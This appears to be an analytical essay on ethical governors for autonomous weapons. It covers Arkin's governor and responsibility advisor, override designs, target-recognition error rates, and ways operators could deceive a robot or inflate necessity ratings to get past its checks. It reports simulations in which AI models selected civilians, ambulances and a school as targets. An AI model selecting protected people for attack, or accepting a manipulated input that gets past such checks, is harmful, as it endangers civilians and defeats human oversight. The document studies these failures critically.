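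The apartment building's protection depends on the same military necessity rating. The hospital has its own prohibition, but the paper rules out damage to the apartments because the target's necessity justifies only limited harm. If someone raised the rating to 5, the governor could approve a strike that damaged the building, as long as it found no position for that weapon that would do less harm. Necessity also affects whether the robot has to attack at all, because the obligation to engage convoys applies "at this level of military necessity". A commander who overrates a target therefore weakens both the limit on harm to the apartments and the condition on when the robot must attack.

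### Double intention

Arkin and his co-authors based the search for a less harmful attack on Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. The doctrine of double effect can excuse a soldier who foresees civilian deaths but does not intend them. Walzer thought this condition was too easy to meet, because soldiers in battle usually have only the enemy in mind. He wanted the soldier to have a second intention, to reduce the foreseeable harm as far as possible, "accepting costs to himself".

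Walzer's example was a factory at Vemork in occupied Norway that made heavy water for German atomic research. In 1943, British and Norwegian officials sent commandos instead of bombers because a raid was less likely to injure civilians. The first attempt failed and 34 men died. The second succeeded without casualties. After the Germans resumed production, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Ordinary double effect might have justified bombing from the start, but double intention required the officials to consider a raid that was more dangerous for the commandos.

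The governor has no intentions, so a search replaces the second intention, to spare civilians. The program compares release positions and rejects the more harmful ones. Engineers can inspect the options it compared, which is an advantage over human intentions. Arkin and colleagues also expected it to consider more options than a typical soldier would.

However, the prototype minimizes harm "as far as possible" only within its listed options. It chooses a weapon and a release position, but does not consider waiting for the taxi to leave or warning the driver. Nor does it accept a lower chance of success to spare him, so it omits the requirement to accept costs that distinguishes Walzer's principle from a simple preference for less harm.

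An unmanned aircraft should be able to accept more risk and delay than a pilot, because flying lower or waiting longer puts no pilot in danger. This removes part of an old dispute about whether soldiers should take risks to protect civilians, but the dispute returns if soldiers on the ground need the convoy destroyed. In this dispute, the philosopher McMahan contrasts the dominant view in the just war tradition with a rival doctrine he calls the "priority of combatants". He also points out that nobody can know the relevant probabilities even approximately, which is a reason to doubt the exact percentages in the weapons table.

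*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a recent paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes readiness scores for autonomous weapons. For responsibility, for example, 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, 1 means minimal legal compliance, and higher numbers mean improvements on that baseline. An optional letter "A" shows that the weapon also follows double intention. Making the whole principle optional seems too lenient, because the duty to take precautions already requires feasible steps to reduce civilian harm. It would be better to use the letter for the willingness to accept extra burdens.

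### What the simulations tested

The two scenarios show that the program can apply its rules to facts that people have given it, but not that a governor would save lives in a war. The researchers wrote the scenarios, chose the weapon data and supplied the harm table. They did not report a field trial or compare the governor with human pilots. They also did not measure how often it would block lawful attacks, which matters because soldiers are likely to switch off a governor that often does so.

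The largest assumption is that the robot identifies its targets correctly. Arkin and his co-authors called this a major assumption in 2009, and they acknowledged in a later overview that such accuracy was beyond the state of the art in most situations. If the system mistakes a school bus for an army truck, the governor may apply its rules correctly to the wrong facts.

A dishonest operator can cause the same failure on purpose. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that researchers had not yet addressed how to give an ethical reasoner correct input, and that the danger of deceit is greatest when someone orders a robot to do wrong. An officer who wanted to bomb the convoy regardless of the taxi could raise the target's necessity without changing any law in long-term memory.

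Arkin called his first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in an earlier technical report, which Schneier quotes in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office had given the project $300,000 over three years, and that it was unclear when, "if ever", the Defense Department intended to use the system.

The readiness scores are meant to provide better evidence. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Penn State and Lockheed Martin, funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plan to generate many variants of a mission and observe how a weapon behaves in each. Their example is the mission with the convoy, the hospital and the taxi. Testing variants would reveal more than running a single script, such as whether moving the taxi by 50 feet changes the governor's decision. But the paper describes a method and reports no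 scores, and the tests would still be simulated.

### A separate check or ethics throughout

The governor intervenes after the controller has proposed an attack. Arkin also sketched an alternative, ethical behavioural control, in which each part of the controller can produce only permissible actions. Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of slides on Arkin's book, compares the two approaches to ways of controlling a steam engine. A governor limits an engine that is running too fast, while ethical behavioural control is like not shovelling in too much coal. Arkin called the alternative "initial thoughts" that needed more research. He and his co-authors expected a deployed robot to have both a governor and constraints on its controller.

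Scheutz argues in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* that filtering out impermissible actions is not enough. Suppose a robot has the rule "in situation *S*, do *A*", but *A* is wrong. An engineer can add a list of forbidden actions, so that the robot does nothing instead. Doing nothing may also be wrong, so the engineer adds it to the list and tells the robot to pick the best remaining action. In some situations, though, every action is on the list. The robot could then choose the action with the highest utility, or score under its ordinary goals, but those goals may give no weight to the harm the action would do.

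Scheutz thinks that the obvious repair, including moral values in the score, only moves the problem. A robot that finds a badly wounded person could carry him to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying him uses too much energy, the robot may choose to wait, although no amount of energy should outweigh his life. The robot may also lack the facts it needs, and collecting them can be dangerous. Scheutz imagines a military vehicle carrying wounded soldiers that receives a call for rescue from behind enemy lines. A detour to find out how strong the enemy is would put the soldiers on board at risk.

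He concludes that robots need to detect morally charged situations and reason explicitly about duties, norms and values throughout their decision-making. This is less urgent for most attack drones than he suggests. A drone can usually hold its fire, and if it only has to decide whether to kill, a filter that defaults to "no" is a sensible design. His argument is stronger for robots that have to rescue or protect people. If a convoy is on its way to massacre a village, a governor that blocks the strike because of the taxi treats its own inaction as permissible, without comparing the driver's life with those of the villagers.

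The bolt-on design is also weak because it checks only lethal responses. When a drone is itself the bomb, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, its flight path needs the same scrutiny as its target.

Integrated ethics would be much harder to build and check. Scheutz admits that researchers do not yet know what human moral competence consists of, so they cannot copy it into a robot. A separate governor is smaller, and engineers can examine it without understanding every part of the controller. For a weapon, it seems best to restrict the controller too but keep the final check separate, so that one programming error is less likely to make both fail.

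### Verified governors

A small governor can also be formally verified. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) verified a governor called a consequence engine, which simulates each available action and removes those with worse results. The engine had already run on small wheeled robots. One robot tried to reach a goal while others, playing humans, moved towards a hole. The first robot could save a "human" by blocking its path, though this normally counted as an undesirable collision.

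In the original description, safety scored 0, a collision 4 and a fall 10. The verified version ranks people ahead of the robot. It first keeps only the actions with the lowest total score for people, then chooses among those by their total score for the robot. It therefore chooses a collision that prevents a fall, since 4 is less than 10. If holding fire harms no civilians, an engine that put civilians first would never permit a strike that might kill someone in the taxi, however important the convoy was. Arkin's table can permit it because the table allows more civilian harm when military necessity is greater.

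In the physical experiments, the robot always saved the "human" when only one was in danger. With two in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. Dennis and her colleagues then rebuilt the system as a program with a simulated 5 × 5 grid and a hole in the centre. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers verified this program by model checking, which covered all its possible executions.

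They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but could not prove that nobody fell into the hole, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot believed a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe the person had fallen in. They also checked the engine's choices separately from the results. If it chose an action that let a human fall, every alternative had to have the same outcome.

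These proofs do not cover a robot whose beliefs are wrong, and they apply to a grid much simpler than the floor on which the real robots moved. Even so, engineers could similarly verify that no execution of Arkin's governor releases a weapon while a prohibition is active. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than two successful demonstrations.

Other verified reasoners separate ethics from planning in the same way. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* describes the ETHAN system, in which a planner labels each plan with the ethical principles it affects and an agent ranks the plans. Model checking verified that the agent follows its ranking, but the result still depends on the planner labelling the plans correctly. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas) (2024)* adds examples including a smart home and a human approaching a hazard.

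*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems (2017)* considers complete formal verification unlikely for complex systems, partly because some of their components, such as learned image classifiers, do not work with symbols. It recommends treating proofs as one kind of evidence and using tests to cover more scenarios. The same limit would apply to the robot-arm governor proposed in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control (2026)*. That governor represents ethical considerations as a changing field of risk and combines this with formal safety constraints.

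Engineers can also enforce rules while a robot is running. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) added an enforcement program to a humanoid robot designed to help diabetic patients with diet and exercise. The program's nine rules have the form "if this happens, do that, unless …", and the last exception that applies takes priority. If a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, and if encouragement has already failed, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and calls a nurse.

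This design answers part of Scheutz's objection because each exception replaces the original action with another one, whereas Arkin's prototype mostly withholds fire. The program enforced the rules with negligible delay in tests in simulation and on a real robot. Users can also add or remove rules while the robot is running. This is convenient in a rehabilitation centre, but an armed robot would need something like Arkin's two-key lock to control such changes.

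## Telling lawful targets from protected people

Protecting a robot's rules from tampering achieves little if the robot cannot detect when a rule applies. An ethical governor may forbid attacks on soldiers who have surrendered, but it will not block an attack on a man with raised hands if the robot's software labels him an active combatant.

### Certainty and its threshold

Arkin's governor forbids an attack when λ, the system's certainty about the target's class, is below the mission threshold τ. The robot can then try to raise λ, for instance by flying closer or using intelligence from elsewhere on the military network. In 2009 the designers had not yet chosen a method for combining such evidence.

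Setting τ is an ethical decision. Suppose the overseers think that killing a civilian by mistake is *k* times as bad as letting a combatant go. On average, shooting then does more good than harm only if λ > *k*(1 − λ), or equivalently λ > *k*/(*k* + 1). A threshold of 95% corresponds to *k* = 19, and a threshold of 99% to *k* = 99. Any threshold the overseers choose implies a value of *k*, even if they never calculate it. Under the 1977 treaty, anyone whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but the treaty gives no figure for how much doubt is enough.

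The threshold also depends on λ being an accurate probability. About 95% of the targets that the system rates at 95% must be combatants, a property engineers call calibration. A system calibrated on its test images can still be badly wrong in a real town, where the proportion of combatants is different.

### How a good detector can be mostly wrong

Suppose a detector scans 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are combatants, and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will flag 19 of the 20 combatants and 49 of the 980 civilians. Only 19 of the 68 people it flags, or 28%, are combatants. A robot that shot everyone flagged would kill more than two civilians for every combatant.

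In general, let *b* be the base rate (the proportion of combatants in the crowd), *d* the proportion of combatants that the detector flags, and *f* its false-alarm rate (the proportion of civilians that it flags). The share of flagged people who are combatants is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For that share to reach 95% with the same detection rate, the detector could make only one false alarm for its 19 correct detections. One false alarm among 980 civilians is a rate of about 0.1%, which is about a fiftieth of the original rate. Showing that the rate is this low would take a lot of testing. If the detector made no mistakes on 3,000 civilians, testers could be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was no higher than 0.1%, but only for similar people in similar conditions.

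The base rate can also make the certainty threshold unreliable. If engineers calibrate the system on images in which half the people are combatants, a score of 95% means the odds that a person is a combatant are 19 to 1. In the town, the odds that a random person is a combatant are 1 to 49. Multiplying the two gives odds of 19 to 49, a probability of 28% again. The robot would report λ = 95%, pass its threshold and fire at someone who is probably a civilian.

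The same detector would do very well in a trench system where 900 of 1,000 people were combatants. It would flag 855 combatants and five civilians, so more than 99% of the people it flagged would be combatants. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics of autonomous weapons overlook such differences between settings. Distinction mostly restricts how armies use weapons, and a weapon's limitations show where commanders may not send it. This seems right, but it is hard for commanders to apply. Before a launch they need to know the detector's error rates and roughly who is in the area, which may change while the drone is in the air.

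Looking twice helps if the errors in the two looks are independent. In the town, counting only people flagged both times would leave about 18 combatants and two or three civilians, so about 88% of those flagged would be combatants. But a spade that resembles a rifle in one video frame will probably resemble one in the next, and an identical drone is likely to make the same mistake.

### What sensors miss

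Equipment is easier to recognise than people. Wood describes distinguishing tanks from civilian objects as largely a matter of object recognition, but notes that some anti-tank weapons, which search for the sounds or ground vibrations of vehicles, could mistake farm or construction machinery for armoured vehicles. Recognising an object also doesn't reveal what surrounds it. Sharkey (2012) points out in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the Harpy drone can identify an enemy radar but can't determine whether it is at an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

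Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics who wants a ban on autonomous lethal targeting, argues that robots lack three things they would need to comply with distinction:

- Adequate sensing. Cameras and heat sensors may establish that something is a human, but not much else.
- A definition of "civilian" that programmers could turn into code. The 1977 treaty defines civilians negatively, as people who are not combatants.
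- The common sense and battlefield awareness that help soldiers decide in unclear cases.

He called Arkin's governor a "back-end system" because it relied entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed.

His view of sensing has held up least well. He thought machines might achieve limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years, but 14 years later the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia already carried software trained to recognise particular types of object. Better cameras do not solve the problem of the missing definition, though.

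Recognising surrender is a more promising task for machines than many critics have assumed. Paul Bello, a co-author of the 2006 Rensselaer paper, later argued with Marcello Guarini that telling combatants from noncombatants often requires attributing mental states to them, such as intentions. Wood replies that the law protects a soldier who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, so the attacker need not guess at a hidden one. The soldier can lay down his weapon and raise his hands, show a white flag or call out. Software can learn to recognise these signs, and makers of some South Korean sentry guns have reportedly claimed that their guns can recognise several.

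Even a clear sign of surrender is useful only if the robot's sensors can detect it. A drone without a microphone cannot detect a shout, and smoke may hide a white flag. Soldiers can also fake surrender to lure an enemy closer, which the law forbids as perfidy. A robot can risk waiting for a better view when a human soldier might not be able to.

Wounds are harder to interpret. The law protects a fighter who cannot defend himself because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A soldier who is bleeding heavily but still shooting remains a lawful target. Whether an attacker should recognise that someone is out of action depends on the information reasonably available at the time. Wood contrasts an infantryman clearing a trench, who can see and hear the wounded, with a fast-jet pilot, who usually cannot.

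Wood argues that an army cannot exploit this standard by buying weapons with poor sensors and then blaming the sensors for mistakes, because a system's limitations determine where an army may use it. The comparison with a jet pilot also fits many drones poorly. A small drone hovering five metres above a trench may have a better view of a wounded man than an infantryman does, so the overseers should hold it to something closer to the infantryman's standard.

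Civilians who fight are probably the hardest case. They lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a farmer may be a lawful target while he lays a mine and a protected civilian when he goes back to ploughing later that day. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause sufficient harm, would cause that harm directly and is connected to the conflict. A camera may show a man on a roof with a telephone, but not whether he is directing mortar fire or making a personal call.

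Wood's reply about surrender does not apply to this man. A soldier has to signal his surrender to gain protection, but a civilian does not have to signal that he is staying out of the fighting. The attacker has to establish that the civilian has joined it. The problem is worst where fighters wear no uniforms, and least serious where a robot attacks only tanks or missiles.

### Foreseeing consequences and detecting lies

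An operator might trick a robot into breaking a rule even if the robot could recognise every object and person perfectly. In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs imagines a robot whose only ethical rule is not to knock down a tower of soda cans that belongs to someone other than its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down a red tower that belongs to someone else, but when the operator steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight ahead, it drives into the cans.

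The robot had the right rule and could detect the tower, but nothing in its program connected driving forward with the tower's collapse. Engineers can add that connection, but they would then have to add that a second tower might fall onto the red one, and so on for every object the robot can push, lift or throw. This is a version of the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. A weapon that checked millions of possible consequences might still be calculating when the enemy attacked.

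Briggs then considers an operator who lies. If the robot accepts everything it is told, the operator can say that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is really green. If it learns to trust its own sensors, the operator can claim that the tower's owner gave it to him, which a camera can't disprove. If it stops believing anyone who has given a forbidden order, it becomes useless to honest people who forgot which tower was which.

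Briggs argues that to do better, the robot needs some theory of mind, an ability to infer what other people believe and intend. It would have to find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order would break it, and wants to go ahead anyway. Asking may be enough if the operator has made a mistake, but a dishonest operator can lie about this as well.

The robots in this example are imaginary, but the problem extends beyond soda cans. An officer could tell a drone that everyone has left a hospital, or give it a flight path that ends at the hospital without ordering an attack. A robot could require independent evidence for any claim that removes someone's protection. It would then reject some true claims, but a mistaken refusal to fire is usually easier to correct than a mistaken killing.

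### Judging between conflicting reports

Independent evidence may itself conflict. The adjudicator program that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed in 2021 receives reports from several machines and grades its belief in a claim *P*. The grades, from weakest to strongest, are:

1. At least one machine believes *P*.
2. Believing *P* is more reasonable than withholding judgement.
3. Believing *P* is more reasonable than believing ¬*P*.
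4. Every machine believes *P*.

Other things being equal, one position is more reasonable than another if more machines hold it.

In their scenario, a NATO squad hears that terrorists are using an old hospital building to prepare an attack on civilians. Before destroying it, the squad wants to know who is inside. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, and the researchers assume that only one of its conditions is in dispute: whether the strike would do enough good on balance. The reports arrive in this order:

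| Report | Verdict on the strike | Strength of belief that the strike fails the condition |
|---|---|---|
| A high-altitude drone detects nobody inside | Fails | 3 |
| A faulty low-altitude drone reports someone both inside and not inside | None | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar detects two people who seem to be assembling a weapon | Passes | 1 |
| The low-altitude drone, now repaired, sees through a window that they are civilians with a car engine | Fails | 3 |

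The adjudicator concludes that the squad should not destroy the building. It also sensibly treats the faulty drone as providing no input, rather than letting the drone's contradiction justify an attack.

However, the final verdict depends on a false report. The high-altitude drone voted against the strike because it classified the building as empty, while the repaired drone voted against it because it detected civilians inside. These reports contradict each other, but the adjudicator counts them as two votes against the radar's one. Without the mistaken drone, the vote would have been tied. A better adjudicator would first decide who was in the building and then judge the strike.

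Counting how many machines agree could also lead to a wrongful attack. If two drones with the same classifier had mistaken the engine for a weapon, they would have outvoted the one with a clear view. The researchers want the adjudicator to weigh the arguments behind each report, which could prevent this, but the grades in their scenario come from counting. For lethal force, the overseers could add a rule that any credible report of civilians blocks the strike until someone refutes the report.

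Bringsjord and his co-authors implemented only part of the reasoning, and they acknowledged assuming that the robots would have the necessary perception. They called human-level perception in robots nearly science fiction, and thought its absence was a large part of why people did not yet need to take the threat of killer robots too seriously. Armies have since used autonomous weapons that lack human-level perception.

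### Would robots behave better than soldiers?

Human soldiers also misidentify people, and some harm civilians deliberately. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that robots could eventually do better, though not perfectly. He gives six reasons:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure.
- It may have better sensors than a human, such as radar that sees through walls.
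- Its designers can leave out fear, anger and the desire for revenge.
- It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore information that contradicts their expectations. Arkin mentions the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a human can.
- In a mixed team, it could report soldiers' misconduct, and its presence might deter some of them.

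Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq as evidence of human failings. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, figures the Sun Journal also reported. Seventeen percent thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

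These results are disturbing, but they do not measure how often soldiers shoot the wrong person, which is the figure we would need to compare with a robot's false alarms. A robot that is physically incapable of beating prisoners may still be unable to tell a prisoner from a combatant. Arkin himself listed recognising combatants among the "daunting problems" that researchers had yet to solve.

The human soldiers against whom robots are compared can also improve. In *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) studied a brigade in Iraq whose leaders discussed ethical problems with their soldiers for 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from war films. Before the training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed reported unnecessarily damaging or destroying private property. About three months afterwards, 5.0% did. The share willing to report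 a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36% to 59%. The surveys relied on soldiers' own accounts and had no untrained comparison group, so the training may not explain the whole change.

Most of Arkin's reasons also apply to a human using a machine. A pilot who flies a drone from another continent is in no physical danger, and she can use the same sensors and combined data as a robot. Arkin worries that such distance numbs people to killing, which is a real drawback. Still, Sharkey observes that Arkin claims robots can perform more ethically than soldiers but does not say that humans could use robots more ethically. It may therefore be fair to compare an autonomous robot with a human whose machine can warn against a shot or block it, but cannot fire by itself.

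In the invented town, a human who checked each flagged person independently, and as accurately as the detector, would have the same effect as the second look, raising the share of combatants among those approved from 28% to about 88%. A human who approved everyone flagged would leave it at 28%. A machine's help is also useless if people misread it. The computer on the *Vincennes* correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

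Officers' accounts of hasty reviews with the Israeli targeting system Lavender suggest that speed makes careful checking less likely. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The US military's early use of Project Maven in Somalia provides real-world evidence about humans aided by AI. Maven is its programme for applying AI to intelligence and targeting. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. Shabibi's companion article for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that there is also no evidence that AI made targeting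 more accurate. The timing does not prove that the software caused the increase, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven began. But these findings do not support the claim that AI assistance already protects civilians.

### Public evidence of recognition errors

In late February 2026, an American missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed an estimated 120 children. It is the deadliest recent misidentification with a detailed public account, and it did not clearly involve a failure of machine vision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times report, says that the United States had classified the building as a naval facility years earlier. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no link to the official target database.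 People reviewed the building several times without updating the database, and the imagery was reportedly seven years old.

Claude, working inside the Maven system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of that war. No public evidence shows that it or any other classifier misidentified the school, and it is unclear whether anyone carried out the optional check on the underlying intelligence. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a Ukrainian drone developer nevertheless saw the strike as exposing a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. An autonomous robot that relied on the same database would have started from the same mistake, however good its camera was. A robot able to recognise a playground might have caught the mistake, but only if its overseers had set it to prioritise its camera over the database.

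Recent tests give little reason to expect general-purpose AI models to tell lawful targets from protected people. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*, a news report from November 2026, describes simulations by Vals AI, an American start-up, in which leading American and Chinese models chose targets from drone and satellite images. The models often selected civilians, ambulances, and wounded or surrendering soldiers. In one scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 selected the Minab school in 70% of runs. These were simulations, and engineers usually give a drone a much narrower classifier, so the results do not measure any weapon's error rate. They do suggest that a generally capable model may still fail to recognise protected people.

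Autonomous strikes provide even less evidence about recognition. The deaths at Zaporizhzhia came from a collision, so they don't show how often the drone's software mistakes one object for another. Ukraine's former defence minister said that the country's tests of fully autonomous systems in Crimea had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. This is a warring party's claim about its own weapons, and the tests targeted fuel stores and military equipment, not people.

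No army appears to have published an autonomous weapon's false-alarm rate in combat, the certainty threshold it used or the proportion of civilians in the area. Official casualty counts cannot provide these figures. The US Department of War's (2026) report on civilian casualties in 2025 includes only casualties from American-operated weapons, and only where the department considers that civilians were more likely than not killed or injured. Such a count cannot show whether a death resulted from a sensor, an old database, a classifier or an officer's judgement.

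## Overrides, errors and responsibility

It is hard to decide who should answer for a death if nobody can establish whether a sensor, a database or an officer caused it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a program, the responsibility advisor, meant to settle part of this question. It makes people accept responsibility explicitly before a mission and again when they override one of the robot's refusals.

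### Accepting responsibility before a mission

The prototype, which the researchers only partly built, takes an operator through five steps:

1. She enters her name, military ID number and the date of her latest training, and a server checks them.
2. She chooses a mission from a list that a superior has already approved.
3. The program shows her the mission's obligations to use lethal force, one at a time and in plain English. She confirms that she is familiar with each one, and then sees news reports of similar cases and the laws that applied to them.
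4. The program shows her any prohibitions that have changed since her training, which she must also accept.
5. She types her name to accept responsibility, and the program passes the rules to the ethical governor.

In the full design, the explanations must also cover why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies its targets and how it decides what response is proportionate. The operator would read ethicists' verdicts on similar past missions. The people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them for the machine, accept responsibility for their own work. This is sensible because an operator has no good way to notice that a programmer has translated a rule badly.

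Under these steps, the operator reviews every obligation to attack, but only the prohibitions that are new to her, because her training covered the rest. An officer who trained 18 months ago would be reminded of her obligation to attack convoys, but not of the prohibition on attacking hospitals. Showing her the main prohibitions as well would take only a few minutes.

To test the program, an experimenter posed as a new user and prepared two missions. For the first, the funeral scenario, the advisor displayed an instruction to attack enemy soldiers but not near cultural property. The second came from a video in which a helicopter pilot is ordered to kill a wounded man, and the advisor displayed the user's duties towards prisoners under the law of war. The test showed that the program displays the right text. It did not show that reading the text makes anyone behave better, and the researchers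 said they were running experiments on this. An officer launching her fortieth mission may click through the screens without reading them, although her signature would still make it harder for her to claim ignorance later.

### Stopping an attack and ordering one

When the governor refuses to attack, the advisor lists each prohibition that the attack would break and explains why it applies. The operator can ask for more detail, down to the relevant law of war. If the mission contains no obligation to attack this target, the advisor can warn her about that too. She can then accept the refusal or override it. The design also lets her override a decision to fire:

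| Governor's verdict | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

A single operator can stop an attack immediately from her console, without first reading an explanation. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Arkin compared this to "a big red button" marked "don't shoot".

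Ordering an attack that the robot has refused is much harder. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior, must send separate coded messages in the correct order. The operator must acknowledge every prohibition she is overriding. Before she fires, the system warns her again and makes her confirm. It sends a report to higher command and to lawyers, and the 2009 design would also notify international authorities. Arkin hoped the prospect of a report would discourage illegal attacks.

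The difference in treatment is reasonable because a mistaken stop usually costs the army a target, while a mistaken order can kill people whom the code protects. But the table contains a hazard that Arkin and colleagues do not discuss. It uses one override signal for both purposes, and the signal simply reverses the governor's verdict. Suppose the governor approves a strike and the operator overrides it. A moment later a bus arrives, and the governor changes its own verdict to "do not fire". If the override signal is still on, it now reverses a refusal, and the robot can fire. The requirement for two people would prevent this only if the software checked it again after every change of verdict. It would be safer to use separate signals and let the stop signal always win:

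Fire only if (the governor approves or two people have ordered the attack) and nobody has pressed stop.

Requiring two people to approve an attack also provides less protection than it seems to, because one may defer to the other. If each would wrongly approve one attack in ten, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly approve only one in 100. But if the operator always does what her superior wants, the rate is still one in ten. A military lawyer outside their unit would be a better second person, though she would take longer to reach.

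Both kinds of override need a radio link, which the drones launched at Zaporizhzhia did not have.

### Whether an overridable robot is still bound by its code

Arkin and colleagues answer this partly by definition. They say an override turns an autonomous robot into "an extension of the warfighter", so the people who ordered the attack must accept all responsibility for it. The robot did not break the code by itself. But the attack kills the same people whoever is responsible, and the overseers wanted to know in advance that the robot would stay within the code.

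An override weakens the guarantee that engineers can try to prove, from the robot never releasing a weapon while a prohibition applies to it never doing so unless two identified people have ordered it. The weaker guarantee is still valuable because it rules out forbidden killings that the software starts by itself and leaves a record of the others.

The researchers took their case for allowing overrides from Michael Walzer, who thought that leaders might have to break the laws of war to avert an imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. They argued that the robot itself should always follow the law and that only humans should be able to set the law aside. But they were not confident about allowing overrides. In the same paper, they generally advised against the override and suggested that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the robot can err only by not firing.

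I/O errors and bad maps are a more ordinary reason to keep some kind of override. The governor might refuse to attack a missile launcher because an old map shows a museum on what is now an empty lot. The operators need to correct that fact, which they can do without suspending the rule that protects museums. A robot could let them record that the museum is gone, along with their evidence and names, while every prohibition stayed in force. If they lied, investigators would have a specific false statement to examine.

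The overseers could also let people override mission rules but not the law. If a commander has banned all strikes within 500 metres of a school, she could lift that ban, but the legal rules on distinction and proportionality would still apply. This seems best because it preserves the commander's authority over her own orders and gives nobody the power to order a war crime through the robot. The 2009 design already lets operators remove prohibitions one at a time, so it would not need a new structure. In a catastrophe of the kind Walzer imagined, leaders could still use other weapons.

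### The ethical adaptor

While an override deals with a decision that people think is wrong, the ethical adaptor responds to a strike that turned out worse than the robot predicted. It keeps a running total called "guilt" and takes weapons away from the robot as the total rises. Arkin and colleagues make clear that "guilt" is only the name of a variable and that the robot feels nothing. They adapted their formula from a psychological model of when people feel guilty.

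After each strike, the robot estimates the harm it caused, using its own sensors, reports from soldiers on the ground and any other intelligence. For each type of harm, such as civilian casualties or damage to civilian buildings, let *d* be the actual harm, *d̂* the harm it predicted and *t* a margin that people set in advance. Guilt increases when

*d* − *d̂* > *t*.

With *t* = 0, one more civilian casualty than predicted is enough. Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also add guilt. The amount added is

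guilt = *a*(β − θ).

- *a* is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the military necessity of the mission. In the prototype it is 1 for low necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.
- β measures how bad the incident was. It adds up four kinds of harm, each multiplied by a weight, and a number from the operators, here called *c*, that can express criticism.
- θ is the robot's guilt threshold, which people set before the mission. It is subtracted from β, so a higher θ makes the robot less sensitive.

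The prototype assigns a weight of infinity to each friendly casualty, 1 to each civilian casualty, 50 to civilian casualties beyond what military necessity allows, and 25 to excessive damage to buildings. The last two weights apply to the size of the misjudgement, apparently in steps, rather than to each death. The researchers chose all four weights arbitrarily.

Suppose a robot on a mission of medium necessity predicts no civilian deaths but kills three people. This counts as one step of excess, and an operator's criticism adds 10. With θ set at 3,

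β = (3 × 1) + (1 × 50) + 10 = 63, and guilt = 0.75 × (63 − 3) = 45.

Suppose also that the robot loses its bombs when its guilt passes 40, its missiles at 70 and all its weapons at 100. It has now lost its bombs. On its next strike, it predicts no deaths but kills one person, and nobody criticises it. That adds 0.75 × (51 − 3) = 36, which brings the total to 81, so it loses its missiles. A third strike with the same result brings the total to 117, and the robot may not use lethal force again until people have reviewed the mission. It can still do other work, such as reconnaissance.

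Guilt can't decrease during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. The adaptor disables the most destructive weapons first, so after each mistake the robot should be able to do less damage if it makes another.

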